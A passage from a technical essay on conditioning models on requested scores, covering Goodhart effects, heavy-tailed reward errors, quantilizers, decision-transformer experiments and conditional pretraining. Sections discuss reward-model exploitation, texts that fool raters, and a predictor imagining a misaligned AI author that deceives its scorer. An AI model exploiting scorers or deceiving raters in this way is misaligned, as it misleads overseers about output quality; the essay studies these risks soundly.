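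If the labels are certain, the exponent has no effect, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. For a score of 3 in the five-text example, every positive weight leaves D at 0.80 and E at 0.20. Frans and colleagues point this out for their simplest label, which marks an action as good whenever its advantage is at least 0, but they found that changing the weight could still improve results in practice.

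One likely reason is that the program applies guidance step by step, when the outcome is still uncertain. In the five-text example, D begins with "The" and E with "We". Of the texts that begin with "The", 7.4% score 3, compared with 2.2% of those that begin with "We". If the program applies a weight of 3 to each token, the probabilities of "The" and D both rise from 0.80 to 0.98. D and E have the same score, so guidance reduces variety without improving quality. It favors openings that more often lead to a high score, even though the model could have reached the same score from the other opening every time.

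Frans and colleagues' main test without a separate value estimate used tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal, with the goal itself as the label. The chance of reaching it varies gradually between actions, so the weight has an effect even in theory. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 increased the average success rate on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it on 3. The rate rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze, and from 13% to 37% in one task of moving a cube using camera images. On some tasks, success fell again when the weight became too high, probably because the agent had moved too far from its data. The theorem assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, and all the tests were simulations.

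Guidance also favors rare texts more slowly than a tilt on open-ended scores does. Suppose raters would call a common text good 90% of the time and a one-in-a-million text good 99% of the time. The guidance weight would have to be about 145 before the model wrote them equally often, because the probability of a "good" label can't exceed 100% and a better text can therefore rate only slightly higher than one already at 90%.

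## What an extreme score is evidence of

A user who requests a high score wants a good text, but every score is an imperfect measurement of quality. A text may have an extreme score because it is very good, because the scorer made a mistake in its favor, or because it came from an unusual source, such as a student who had seen the answer key. A model that has learned the posterior writes all three kinds of text, each as often as it occurs at that score. Whether requesting a higher score produces a better text therefore depends on what usually causes high scores.

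### Quality plus error

In the simplest model, a text's score is its true quality $V$ plus an error $X$. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then a text that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other half of its score is expected to be luck. $V$ and $X$ are interchangeable here, so their expected values given the score must be equal, and they add up to 4.

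Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, give a formula that also covers unequal variances. For independent errors it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\; s$$

If the error has four times the variance of quality, a text that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 0.8. If the variances are equal, its expected quality is 2. If that score is instead the average of four such ratings with independent errors, the error variance falls to a quarter and the expected quality rises to 3.2.

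Because of this effect, called regression toward the mean, high-scoring texts are on average worse than their scores suggest. Expected quality still rises in proportion to the score, so a model with the exact posterior would write better texts for a request of 8 than for 4. But high-scoring examples are hard to find. With equal variances, about one text in 430 scores above 4, and about one in 130 million scores above 8.

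### Errors with heavy tails

Large values are very rare in a normal distribution. Fewer than 1% of values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are more than 5 above it. A score of 4 is therefore more likely to come from moderate quality and moderate luck than from a very large amount of either. That changes if large errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

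Suppose half of all texts are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. The table gives the chance that a text is good, given its score, for three independent error distributions, each with a scale of 1. The last is Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a common model for data with occasional extreme values.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
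|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |

A good text needs an error of 9 to score 10, and a bad text needs an error of 10. If errors are normal, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as one of 10, so the text is almost certainly good. Under the Laplace distribution, each additional point of error is 2.7 times less likely than the last, however large the error already is, so scores above 1 are no stronger evidence of quality than a score of 1. With Student's t, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as one of 10, so such an extreme score is weak evidence of quality, and the chance that the text is good falls back towards the 50% it had before scoring.

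*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern holds whenever quality has an upper and a lower limit. The paper studies best-of-N selection, in which a program samples N texts and keeps the one with the highest score. The proof uses the average quality of texts at each score, which is also the average quality a conditionally trained model produces when a user requests that score.

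For quality without an upper limit, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state conditions under which selection for high scores achieves nothing in the limit:

1. $V$ and $X$ are independent, and $V$ has a finite mean.
2. $X$ is subexponential, which means that $P(X_1 + X_2 > t)/P(X > t)$ approaches 2 as $t$ grows, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent errors. When two such errors have a huge sum, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it.
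3. $V$ has a sufficiently lighter tail than $X$: for some $p > 1$, $t^p\,P(V > t)/P(X > t)$ approaches 0.

Then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

Expected quality can rise at first, as in the last column of the table, before returning to the average. In the opposite case, $P(X > t+1)/P(X > t)$ approaches 0, as it does for normal errors. Expected quality then grows without limit if $X$ and $V$ are independent and $V$ has a finite mean and no upper bound.

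Some readers of the forum post thought "catastrophic" was too strong a word for a return to the average. The reply was that a model no better than its base model is a bad outcome for a developer who has worked to align it.

A scale that ends at 5 can have the same problem, even though it has no tail in the technical sense. If raters accidentally give a 5 to 1% of texts, and only one text in 1,000 deserves a 5, then about 91% of the fives are accidents.

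### Errors that depend on quality

Independence is the weakest assumption here. One commenter gave the example of an expert whose opinion is a fair guide to ordinary research proposals but may be worthless for one that contains very clever manipulation, and an error of that kind is not random noise.

Even normally distributed errors can make high scores misleading if the size of the errors depends on quality. In the example of good and bad texts, suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 2 for bad texts and 1 for good ones. A text that scores 2 then has a 67% chance of being good, but the chance falls to 14% at a score of 4 and below 2% at a score of 5. Gui and colleagues prove that as the score rises, expected quality approaches the quality level with the most variable errors. So if the scorer is least reliable on bad texts, extremely high scores select for bad texts.

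Kwa and colleagues give a similar counterexample with unlimited quality. Quality is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for texts with a quality between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. As the score rises, ordinary texts with large errors soon outnumber excellent ones. The paper puts the limit of expected quality at 0. It should be 1, because the better of the ordinary texts need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score, but quality stops improving in either case. With independent errors of the same variance it would rise forever, so a scorer that judges the best texts perfectly can be less safe than one that makes errors everywhere. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix to the forum post, shows that if errors are independent of quality, selecting for a high score never gives a worse result than choosing at random. Without independence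 that guarantee fails, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out two cases in which quality and error can be dependent. If they are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, expected quality still rises in proportion to the score, whatever their correlation. If the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest for the worst texts, expected quality falls to its minimum as the score rises. For one choice of parameters, with an average quality of 1, texts that score above 30 have an expected quality of about 0.001.

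### What reward models do at the top

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores it gave 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the reward model would overrate, but those they found were too improbable to be good exploits. A model that wrote the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A model that sampled only from the highest-scoring one in 600,000 ordinary texts would have the same divergence and get far more reward.

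Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but those errors may still depend on quality. In earlier experiments at OpenAI, strong optimization against a reward model eventually lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors depended on quality.

Gui and colleagues tested this more directly, using problems whose answers a program can check. They had 13 reward models score 32 answers to each problem in five sets of tasks, then compared the answers in the top eighth of scores with the average answer. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, the top-scoring answers were correct more often than average. All six exceptions involved writing Python programs. For three reward models, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct less often than one picked at random, by 8 to 17 percentage points.

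Failures at the highest scores were rare in these tests but serious when they happened. The tests also went no further than the best of 32 answers, and Gui and colleagues show that no finite set of samples can rule out a downturn at scores more extreme than those in the set.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to limit the damage from errors in the score when nobody knows what those errors are. Her quantilizer ranks options by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, such as the actions that people would take. Conditioning a language model on a score in the top 5% does the same with texts, with $q = 0.05$.

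Each text above the threshold becomes exactly $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every other text becomes impossible. (A text that straddles the threshold gets a smaller increase.) So no text's probability rises by more than a factor of $1/q$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{quantilizer} \,\|\, \text{base}) = \log \frac{1}{q}$$

For the top 5%, the factor is 20 and the divergence is about 3 nats.

The factor also limits any harm that the score leaves out. If the base model writes a disastrous text once in 10,000 attempts, a 5% quantilizer does so at most once in 500. But a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ could do so once in 10, and at $q = 0.0001$ every text could be a disaster. The bound covers the worst case, in which all the disasters have top scores, and they could fill more of the top fraction when it is smaller. A request for a score that never occurs has $q = 0$, so there is no bound.

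An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three texts with base probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. People would find them acceptable with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The rare third text has a feature that the reward model overvalues, so the rewards come out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Selecting ever smaller fractions gives these results:

| Fraction selected | Largest increase in probability | Average acceptability |
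|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 0.74 |
| Top 51% | 2 | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 10 | 0.80 |
| Top 5% | 20 | 0.70 |
| Top 2% | 50 | 0.40 |

Mild selection removes the mediocre second text. Strong selection removes the good one as well.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee for scores that can only overstate performance. If the score overstates performance by $k$ on average under the base distribution, it does so by at most $k/q$ on average under the quantilizer. No other strategy that raises the probability of any action by at most the same factor has a better worst case. The guarantee fails if the score can also understate performance without limit, because large understatements can then cancel out large overstatements in the average and conceal them.

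Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, such as one that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that maximized the flawed reward. But only the most selective quantilizer on the hopping task was clearly better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations, and on the other two tasks quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation.

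A bound from *Correlated Proxies* (2024) allows errors in both directions and doesn't assume independence. It uses only the correlation $r$ between score and quality in the base distribution. For a quantilizer it becomes

$$\text{gain in quality} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in score} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\left(\tfrac{1}{q} - 1\right)}\right)$$

with both gains in standard deviations. If scores are normal and $r$ is 0.9, selecting the top 5% guarantees a gain in quality of at least 0.18. For the top 1% the score rises further, but the term under the root grows faster, and the formula allows a loss of 1.86. Quality may well improve anyway, but the correlation no longer guarantees it.

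### Three ways to set the request

A user can request a fixed score, a percentile, or a score drawn with the exponential weights of the tilted distribution. These requests respond differently to a scoring error. Suppose a glitch gave one text in a corpus of a million a score of 50, and all the others scored 5 or less. A fixed request for 4 never produces the mis-scored text. A request for the top 5% produces it once in 50,000 attempts on average. Exponential weights with $\beta = 1$ produce it almost every time, since its weight of $e^{50}$ is more than ten trillion times the combined weight of all the other texts. A request for the training maximum does the same.

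*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* compares an agent with a fixed target to a satisficer, which settles for any result that is good enough. But a fixed score may be common for one prompt and nearly unreachable for another, so the user doesn't know how extreme the request is. A percentile controls this directly, and the post favors it, but it has to be calculated among continuations of the same prompt. If only one in 1,000 continuations of an abusive message would rank in the top 5% of the whole corpus, requesting that top 5% multiplies the probabilities of those continuations by 1,000 instead of 20.

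With exponential weights, the KL penalty is supposed to keep the model from drifting too far from the base model. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can't do this if scores have a heavy tail. If one text in a billion scores above 1,000, raising that share to one in 1,000 adds at least 1 to the average score but only about 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. Further out in the tail, the same gain requires even less divergence, so some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no divergence from the base model. Nearly all their outputs are the same as the base model's, but a few have extremely high scores.

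*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. Any fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average reward, provided the tail isn't too heavy. In tests with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and a KL penalty, the reward used in training kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Higher-order Rényi penalties made the collapse much less severe. A quantilizer's divergence from the base model is $\log(1/q)$ under either measure, because all the selected texts become more likely by the same factor.

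### The safety case for conditional training

In a forum post about *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues argue that conditional training is less likely than reinforcement learning to cause serious failures in more capable systems. They offer their arguments as hypotheses, and each is open to a fairly natural objection.

One argument for conditional training is that it doesn't optimize a model to maximize reward. The model only learns what high-reward text is like, so it should exploit the reward model less. That describes the training fairly, but a user can bring back the pressure to exploit the reward model by requesting a more extreme score. If raters gave their highest marks to confident falsehoods, a model that has learned the posterior will write confident falsehoods when asked for the highest mark. Texts that fool raters are much the same problem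 whether the model reaches them through optimization or conditioning. It is safer to request a high score that people regularly earn.

Korbak and colleagues also expect more varied output. The uniform answers of text-davinci-002 are some evidence against relying on this, and the model has fewer texts to imitate as the requested score becomes more extreme.

Their comparison with quantilizers is stronger. Conditioning on "good" text doesn't push a model beyond the threshold, and in their experiments the label covered roughly the safest 5% of sentences. But the label applied to one sentence at a time. If each of ten sentences comes from the top 5% of possible continuations, the probability of the whole passage can rise by a factor of $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, so the 5% bound on each sentence does little to constrain the passage. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015),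 mentions the same weakness in general terms, noting that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Another argument is that the trained model remains a predictor of web text, which people can reason about more easily than an agent shaped by reinforcement learning. With the right prompt, it might predict only well-meaning authors. A commenter worried that suppressing a trait such as toxicity would distort the model's picture of the world. A model that never predicts hostile behavior may have trouble avoiding it. The commenter later said this objection might rest on a misreading of the paper, and it applies better to filtering, which removes the toxic text. A conditional model still learns from that text under the other label. But the "good" sentences it generates describe an unusually polite world, so they would be a poor guide to how strangers will react to an insult.

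Training on human writing is also supposed to steer the model away from catastrophic outcomes, since people rarely write about them as desirable. Korbak and colleagues say this depends on prompts being close to the training data. A request for a score higher than any in training is not close to that data.

They also count conditional training's fixed corpus as an advantage, because the model can't influence what it learns from. Developers give up this advantage when they retrain a model on its own outputs. But with a fixed corpus, the model doesn't train on relabelled attempts, which could correct it when it falls short of a request.

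Their last argument is that predicting the next token is a simple and short-sighted objective, which may make long-term goals such as deception less likely to develop. Nobody has established this. A network can predict text well in many ways, and a low training loss doesn't show which one it uses.

### The imagined author

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, examine what would follow if a language model really were a predictor. They assume that it has an internal model of the world and of how text from that world ends up in its training data, and that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible, without choosing early words to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model treats a prompt as an observation and infers what probably caused it. In their example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there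 yesterday.

A requested score is also an observation, and a very high one may be the result of an author's unusual abilities. Suppose the model assigns a 1% prior probability to a text having been written by an AI. Suppose also that one human text in 1,000 scores 9, compared with one AI text in 10. Given a score of 9, the author is then about equally likely to be a person or an AI. If one human text in a million scores 10, compared with one AI text in 100, then conditioning on a requested score of 10 raises the probability of an AI author to about 99%.

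The danger is that the imagined AI may be misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. If a tenth of AI authors are trying to deceive the scorer, and are ten times as likely as the others to get a 10 as a result, they account for more than half of the AI texts with that score. A model that predicts such an author will write what that author would write, including any deception. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this would be a reason to distrust the model even if it were no more capable than a person, just as one shouldn't trust a person who was doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

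Hubinger and colleagues' main remedy is to add conditions that make a human author more likely. In the example, suppose a byline and a date reduce the share of AI authors to one in a million. When the model is asked for a score of 10, the probability of an AI author is then only 1%. But a model can condition only on what appears in its data, and bylines can be false. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that details recorded during data collection, such as web addresses, are better evidence, though these can be wrong too. A sufficiently extreme request also outweighs any fixed amount of evidence. If people reach some score only once in ten billion texts, and AI systems still reach it once in 100, the probability of an AI author returns to 99%, even with the byline and date. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend the approach only for human-level and slightly superhuman work.

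For reward-conditioned models, the weak point of the argument is the step from a text's score to who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues list many other things a language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, and such a model might associate a high score only with a style of writing. If the requested score is higher than any in the training data, predicting what an AI author would write is only one way the network might extrapolate.

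When Hubinger and colleagues wrote in January 2023, a predictor would have had to invent an author with superhuman abilities. AI systems have since found mathematical results that had eluded people, and text about those results is now available for training. Much other writing is partly the work of AI. Gui and colleagues, for instance, disclose that AI tools helped draft and edit their paper and organize its code. A model trained on such text has real examples to associate with scores beyond earlier human work. An AI author is therefore a more natural inference, but the examples also make it clearer what such an author would write. If most of the AI texts with top scores contain correct and useful work, a request for such a score should mostly produce correct and useful work too, as long as the scorer could tell correct work from convincing mistakes. Asking for a human author now has a bigger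 drawback, though, because a request for text from before these systems existed also limits the model to what people could do at the time.

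## Experiments in games and simulated robots that vary the requested return

In a game or a robot simulator, researchers can raise the requested return in small steps and measure what the agent earns each time. The simulator computes the return exactly, so scoring errors can't explain a gap between the requested and earned returns. Most of the tests below use simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward quickly: HalfCheetah and Walker, which have two legs, and Hopper, which has one. The training data again come from episodes recorded while a mediocre agent was training, episodes from its final version, or a mixture of mediocre and expert episodes.

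### Requests within the range of the data

Chen and colleagues requested a wide range of returns from decision transformers trained on four Atari games and on the training histories of simulated robots. The Atari data contained 500,000 steps per game, 1% of a learning agent's experience. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. Chen and colleagues claim only a correlation for the other tasks, which is a weaker result because an agent that always earned half the requested return would also have a perfect correlation.

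In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) measured how far the returns agents earned were from the returns requested. They requested seven evenly spaced returns, from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of the training data, and rescaled the results so that the lowest request was 0 and the highest 100. On this scale, an agent that ignored the request and always earned 50 would miss by 29 on average. Across four robots, the decision transformer missed by 13 after learning from training histories, by 17 after learning from the mixtures, and by 29 after learning from the mediocre agents' episodes. The last result is no better than ignoring the request, though the scale exaggerates errors if a dataset's returns lie close together. Chen and colleagues' near-perfect match is consistent with the miss of only 7 for HalfCheetah's training history, but not with the miss of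 20 for Pong.

On Ant, a four-legged robot, the decision transformer earned much more than requested at every level. The agent kept earning reward at a steady rate after reaching the requested return, which pushed the remaining target far below zero. Tanaka and colleagues found that the network gave most of its attention weight to the states and very little to the target returns. They built a network with a separate attention layer that processes only the returns and a second component that uses each return to rescale the state and action next to it. On Ant's training history, the average gap between requested and earned return fell from 23 to 3.5. So a network can fail to follow requests even when the data contain enough information to follow them.

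Upside-down reinforcement learning had a similar problem. When Srivastava and colleagues joined the command to the observation, their results were inconsistent, so they let the command multiply other signals, as Kumar and colleagues did. They then tested an agent that lands a spacecraft, running 100 episodes for each requested return. The correlation between requested and achieved returns was about 0.98. Most of the later training episodes had returns close to the maximum, but the agent could still land badly when a low return was requested, using what it had learned early in training.

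Asking for the highest return in the training data can also work when few episodes reach it. In a task from Chen and colleagues, an agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and open a door in a third. Success earns a return of 1 and failure earns 0. Random actions succeed 3.1% of the time, or about 31 times in 1,000 episodes. When asked for a return of 1, a decision transformer trained on 1,000 random episodes succeeded 72% of the time, and one trained on 10,000 succeeded 95% of the time. Imitating only the successful episodes worked equally well. This fits Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem, since the task involves little luck.

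### When a higher request changes little

For their main results on simulated robots, Chen and colleagues requested roughly an expert's return, or half of that for HalfCheetah. The table gives those results in points and compares them with imitation of the same episodes without a requested return.

| | Requested | Training history: imitation | Training history: with request | Mediocre agent: imitation | Mediocre agent: with request |
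|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6,000 | 250 | 4,260 | 5,070 | 5,010 |
| Hopper | 3,600 | 880 | 2,670 | 2,060 | 2,180 |
| Walker | 5,000 | 1,700 | 3,060 | 3,550 | 3,400 |

The requested return made a large difference with the training histories and almost none with the mediocre agent's episodes. Bayes' rule may explain why. A training history contains the behavior of many agents, from beginners to the final, mediocre version, so a high return is strong evidence that one of the later agents was acting. The mediocre agent's episodes all come from one policy. Its better and worse episodes probably differ in many small ways over as many as 1,000 steps, with no single action changing the chance of a high return by much. If so, the network has little to learn from the requested return, and its behavior stays close to imitation.

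On the robot data, the decision transformer in effect filtered out the weaker episodes. It averaged 56.1 over eight datasets, on the usual scale where 100 is an expert's score, while imitating the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7. The Atari results were different because the datasets were so small. In Breakout, the decision transformer scored 77, compared with 41 for imitating all the data and 10 for imitating the best 10%. It had apparently learned something useful from the weaker episodes.

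Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested requested returns from roughly zero to expert level in steps of 100 points, with 30 episodes per request. They used the same range for all three of a robot's datasets, so many of the requests were probably above the highest return in the mediocre agent's data. They measured the root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily, again with an expert's score as 100. The decision transformer's error averaged 21.4 over nine datasets. On HalfCheetah, the agents they tested hardly reacted to the request.

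This result and the near-perfect match on HalfCheetah could both hold if the agent follows requests quite well within the range of its data and levels off above that range. The decision transformer's best reported score with HalfCheetah's training history is about 37. An agent that followed every request up to 37 perfectly and stayed at 37 for all higher ones would have an error of 29 over the whole range, close to the measured error of 31.

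Levelling off can't explain the error of 20 on the mixed dataset, because that dataset includes expert episodes. The error may instead come from requests for moderate returns. A dataset that combines a mediocre agent's episodes with an expert's has plenty of examples near each agent's usual return but may have few in between, so moderate requests can also fall outside the data. An agent that scored 43 for requests up to 66 and 90 for anything higher would have a similar error, 19.

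Requesting a higher return can also fail when returns depend partly on luck. In Srivastava and colleagues' game TakeCover, monsters appear at random and shoot fireballs, and the agent earns 1 for each step it survives, up to 2,100. When the researchers requested longer survival, survival times became more variable but did not rise on average. The longest episodes in the training data were presumably long partly because of where the fireballs went, which the request can't control.

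The random seed can affect how closely an agent follows the requested return. Srivastava and colleagues trained two agents, identical except for the seed, on a version of the spacecraft task that gives the whole reward at the end. One agent's returns closely matched the requests. The other earned more than 200, the usual standard for solving the task, for all but very low requests. A user who tested only high requests would have thought the agents equally good.

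### When a higher request makes the result worse

The clearest drop in achieved return is the one mentioned earlier from *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, where Hopper's average return fell once the requested return passed 320. The diffusion model, trained on the mixed dataset, generates a whole trajectory for the requested return, and a second network works out the actions needed to follow it. The drop began below the theoretical maximum of 400, but perhaps not below the highest return in the training data, which may have been well under 400.

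A drop of this kind is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' theory, in which the bound on the network's error grows with the requested return. But we can't use an upper bound to predict where the drop will start, or to conclude that it must happen. The robot's body may also contribute, since a one-legged robot that makes a mistake is likely to fall over and lose the rest of its reward.

Chen and colleagues found a milder case with HalfCheetah. Their agent did better when they requested half of an expert's return than when they requested all of it, which they attributed to the low returns in the training data. The agent had two legs and a different kind of network, so Hopper's poor balance isn't the only possible cause.

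If an agent's behavior doesn't depend on the requested return, an extreme request can't make it worse. Tanaka and colleagues improved a network's response to the requested return, which should make the agent more useful for requests within the range of the training data but might also make it behave worse for requests above that range. Their tests stopped at the top 5% of training returns, so they don't show whether this happens.

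### Returns above the data

Chen and colleagues report that on the Atari game Seaquest, requesting a return higher than that of the best training episode produced returns higher than that episode's. This would be extrapolation, but some of their numbers are hard to reconcile. Their main Seaquest test requested a return of 1,450, which they describe as about five times the training maximum, so the maximum would be about 290. Yet a network that imitated the same data without a requested return averaged 969. Imitation is unlikely to average more than three times the best episode it learned from, so 290 and 969 are probably in different units.

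One possible explanation is that agents of the kind that produced these data usually learn from clipped rewards, which count every gain as 1 however many points it is worth. If the comparison with the best training episode also mixed clipped rewards with game points, the agent may not have beaten that episode. The same oddity appears in Qbert, where imitation averaged 2,464 although the implied training maximum is 500. In Pong, each point counts as 1 anyway, so the units agree, and the agent averaged 17 when asked for the training maximum of about 20.

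In a small experiment, the same researchers recorded 1,000 random walks of ten steps on a network of 20 points, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal, so the shortest path has the highest return. They let the model predict its own return and multiplied the predicted probability of a path of length $k$ by $(T+1-k)^{10}$, where $T$ is the maximum length, to favor short paths. The resulting paths were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them occurred in none of the training walks because the model had joined parts of different walks.

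Requesting a high return can produce better results than the best recorded episode if that episode is only the best of a limited sample. A random walk could have taken any of these new paths, so a perfect posterior would include them even though the sample did not. In the stitching example discussed earlier, however, episodes from one starting point always took the wrong turn, so no amount of similar data would have included the right path.

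*Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that receives a requested return and outputs all the weights of a second network, which controls the agent. In each round of training, the program generates new policies, adds random noise to their weights, measures their returns and stores them as further examples. It groups the stored policies by return so that common returns don't dominate training.

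They tested the finished generator on a pendulum-balancing task, a swimming robot and Hopper, averaging results over ten episodes per request and five training runs. Achieved returns closely matched requested returns across the range. In their main comparison, the method reached mean final returns of 1,000 on the pendulum (the maximum), 300 on the swimmer and 2,070 on Hopper.

Di Ventura and colleagues conclude that the generator can produce policies with new returns without further training. They don't say whether these returns were higher than the best stored policy's or between those of two stored policies. If the stored policies had returns of 1,400 and 1,600, a policy that earned 1,500 would count as new, but producing it would be interpolation. The rise in returns during training also depends on noise and repeated measurement, so it isn't evidence that requesting a high return is enough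 by itself to produce better policies.

Generating weights this way can also fail because two quite different policies can have the same return. A network trained to minimize squared error will then output something like the average of their weights, which may not work at all. This rarely happened in the experiments. Di Ventura and colleagues suspect that the generator's starting weights keep all its policies similar enough to average safely.

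The clearest improvement on the data comes from a method that adds dynamic programming. Yang and Zhang train a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. During training, the program also changes the requested return by a random amount $\delta$ and compares the action chosen before the change, $a$, with the one chosen after it, $a^\delta$. It penalizes the agent unless

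$$\mathrm{sign}(\delta)\,\big(Q(s, a^\delta) - Q(s, a)\big) \ge 0$$

A higher requested return must not lead to an action with a lower estimated value. The penalty only enforces this order. When Yang and Zhang instead rewarded the agent for maximizing the difference in value, its performance on Hopper and Walker collapsed.

This rule applies to requests above the training maximum, which Bayes' rule does not cover, because the estimated values still apply there. Yang and Zhang prove that for an extremely high request, the best the network can do is choose the action with the highest estimated value. The proof assumes that the data contain every action in every state. It also takes the value estimates as given, so the result can be no better than those estimates.

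Trained on the mediocre agent's HalfCheetah episodes, their agent scored 65 and the decision transformer scored 43. Imitating those episodes also gives about 43, so 65 is probably higher than the score of any episode in the data. Without the penalty, their agent's score fell to 43. It was also 43 when the random changes to the request had a standard deviation of only 500 points, but about 65 at every setting they tried from 1,000 to 50,000 points. The network evidently needed training on requests far from the recorded returns, with $Q$ used to identify the better actions.

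The agent also followed requests more closely, with an average error of 9.0 over the nine datasets, against 21.4 for the decision transformer. On the mediocre HalfCheetah data its error was 12.4, about what an agent would get if its score matched every request up to 65 and stayed at 65 for higher requests. So the method raised the score at which the agent levels off. Two earlier methods that use estimated values to push every action towards higher returns also scored well at high requests, but their errors averaged 34 and 33 because they push for high scores whatever the request.

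In another test, Yang and Zhang used the requested return to set HalfCheetah's speed. They found suitable requests for the slowest and fastest target speeds by trial and error and interpolated between them. Over 200 steps, the penalty for running at the wrong speed averaged 142 for their agent and 765 for the decision transformer. They also tried target speeds above the benchmark's usual range, but the training data already included faster running, so this doesn't show extrapolation.

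### Applying the results to text

A text with a single score gives the model one fixed target, while most of these agents receive a new target after every step. Chen and colleagues tested a setup closer to text in which Hopper received its whole return at the end of the episode, so the target stayed constant until then. The decision transformer's score barely changed on the mixed data (107.6 to 107.3), but fell from 82.7 to 78.5 on the training history and from 67.6 to 60.7 on the mediocre agent's episodes. A constant target therefore seems workable, at least for one high request per dataset. Srivastava and colleagues varied the request in a similar task, the spacecraft with a delayed reward, and the outcome there depended on the random seed.

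The simulators also leave out the problem of misleading scores. A HalfCheetah robot that earns 6,000 points has run fast, but a text that gets the requested score may still be bad. Robots can often earn more by doing more of the same thing, such as running faster, but writers can less often improve their scores this way.

Language models also start with much more knowledge. Chen and colleagues' robot agents were small three-layer networks that learned about high returns only from the recorded episodes. A pretrained language model's training data includes reviews, marked essays and arguments about what makes writing good, so the model might better interpret a request for a score it has never seen. But the data also includes jokes about giving something 11 out of 10, so a request for 11 might just produce another joke.

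## Experiments with language models trained on scored text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues trained small models from scratch with control tokens for good and bad text, and most later work builds on theirs. Researchers have since tried using larger models, using hundreds of labels instead of two, and dropping the labels before deployment. Almost all of these experiments use categories rather than a numerical scale, so they provide more evidence about asking a model for good text than about asking it for the best text.

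### Six ways to train on the same text

Korbak and colleagues gave all their models the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. They trained each model on 3.32 billion tokens, about the ideal amount for that size.

The experiments covered three tasks. In the first, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. In the second, a detector counted pieces of personal information, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and divided the count by the number of characters. The text for both tasks came from the Pile, a large public collection. The third task used 1.5 million Python files and a program that counted violations of PEP8, the Python style guide, in each line.

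On each task they compared standard training with five alternatives, which differ in how they treat low-scoring text.

| Method | Treatment of a low-scoring sentence or line |
|---|---|
| Standard training | Imitate it like any other |
| Conditional training | Imitate it after a "bad" token |
| Filtering | Leave it out if its document has a low average score |
| Unlikelihood training | Make its tokens less probable |
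| Reward-weighted regression | Imitate it, but with less weight |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, with the weight based on how far the score differs from a predicted score |

### What "good" meant

For the toxicity task, a sentence counted as good if the classifier gave it a toxicity probability of at most 0.00056. This threshold is strict, which fits the researchers' later remark that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good token. For the other two tasks, text counted as good if the detector or style checker found no violations. Violations make the score negative, so text without any scores 0, the highest possible. Asking for "good" text in these two tasks therefore meant asking for the highest score in the training data, which a great many sentences and lines shared.

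The Bayesian reading applies easily here because the training data included plenty of examples of "good" text. The study doesn't test requests for scores higher than any in the training data.

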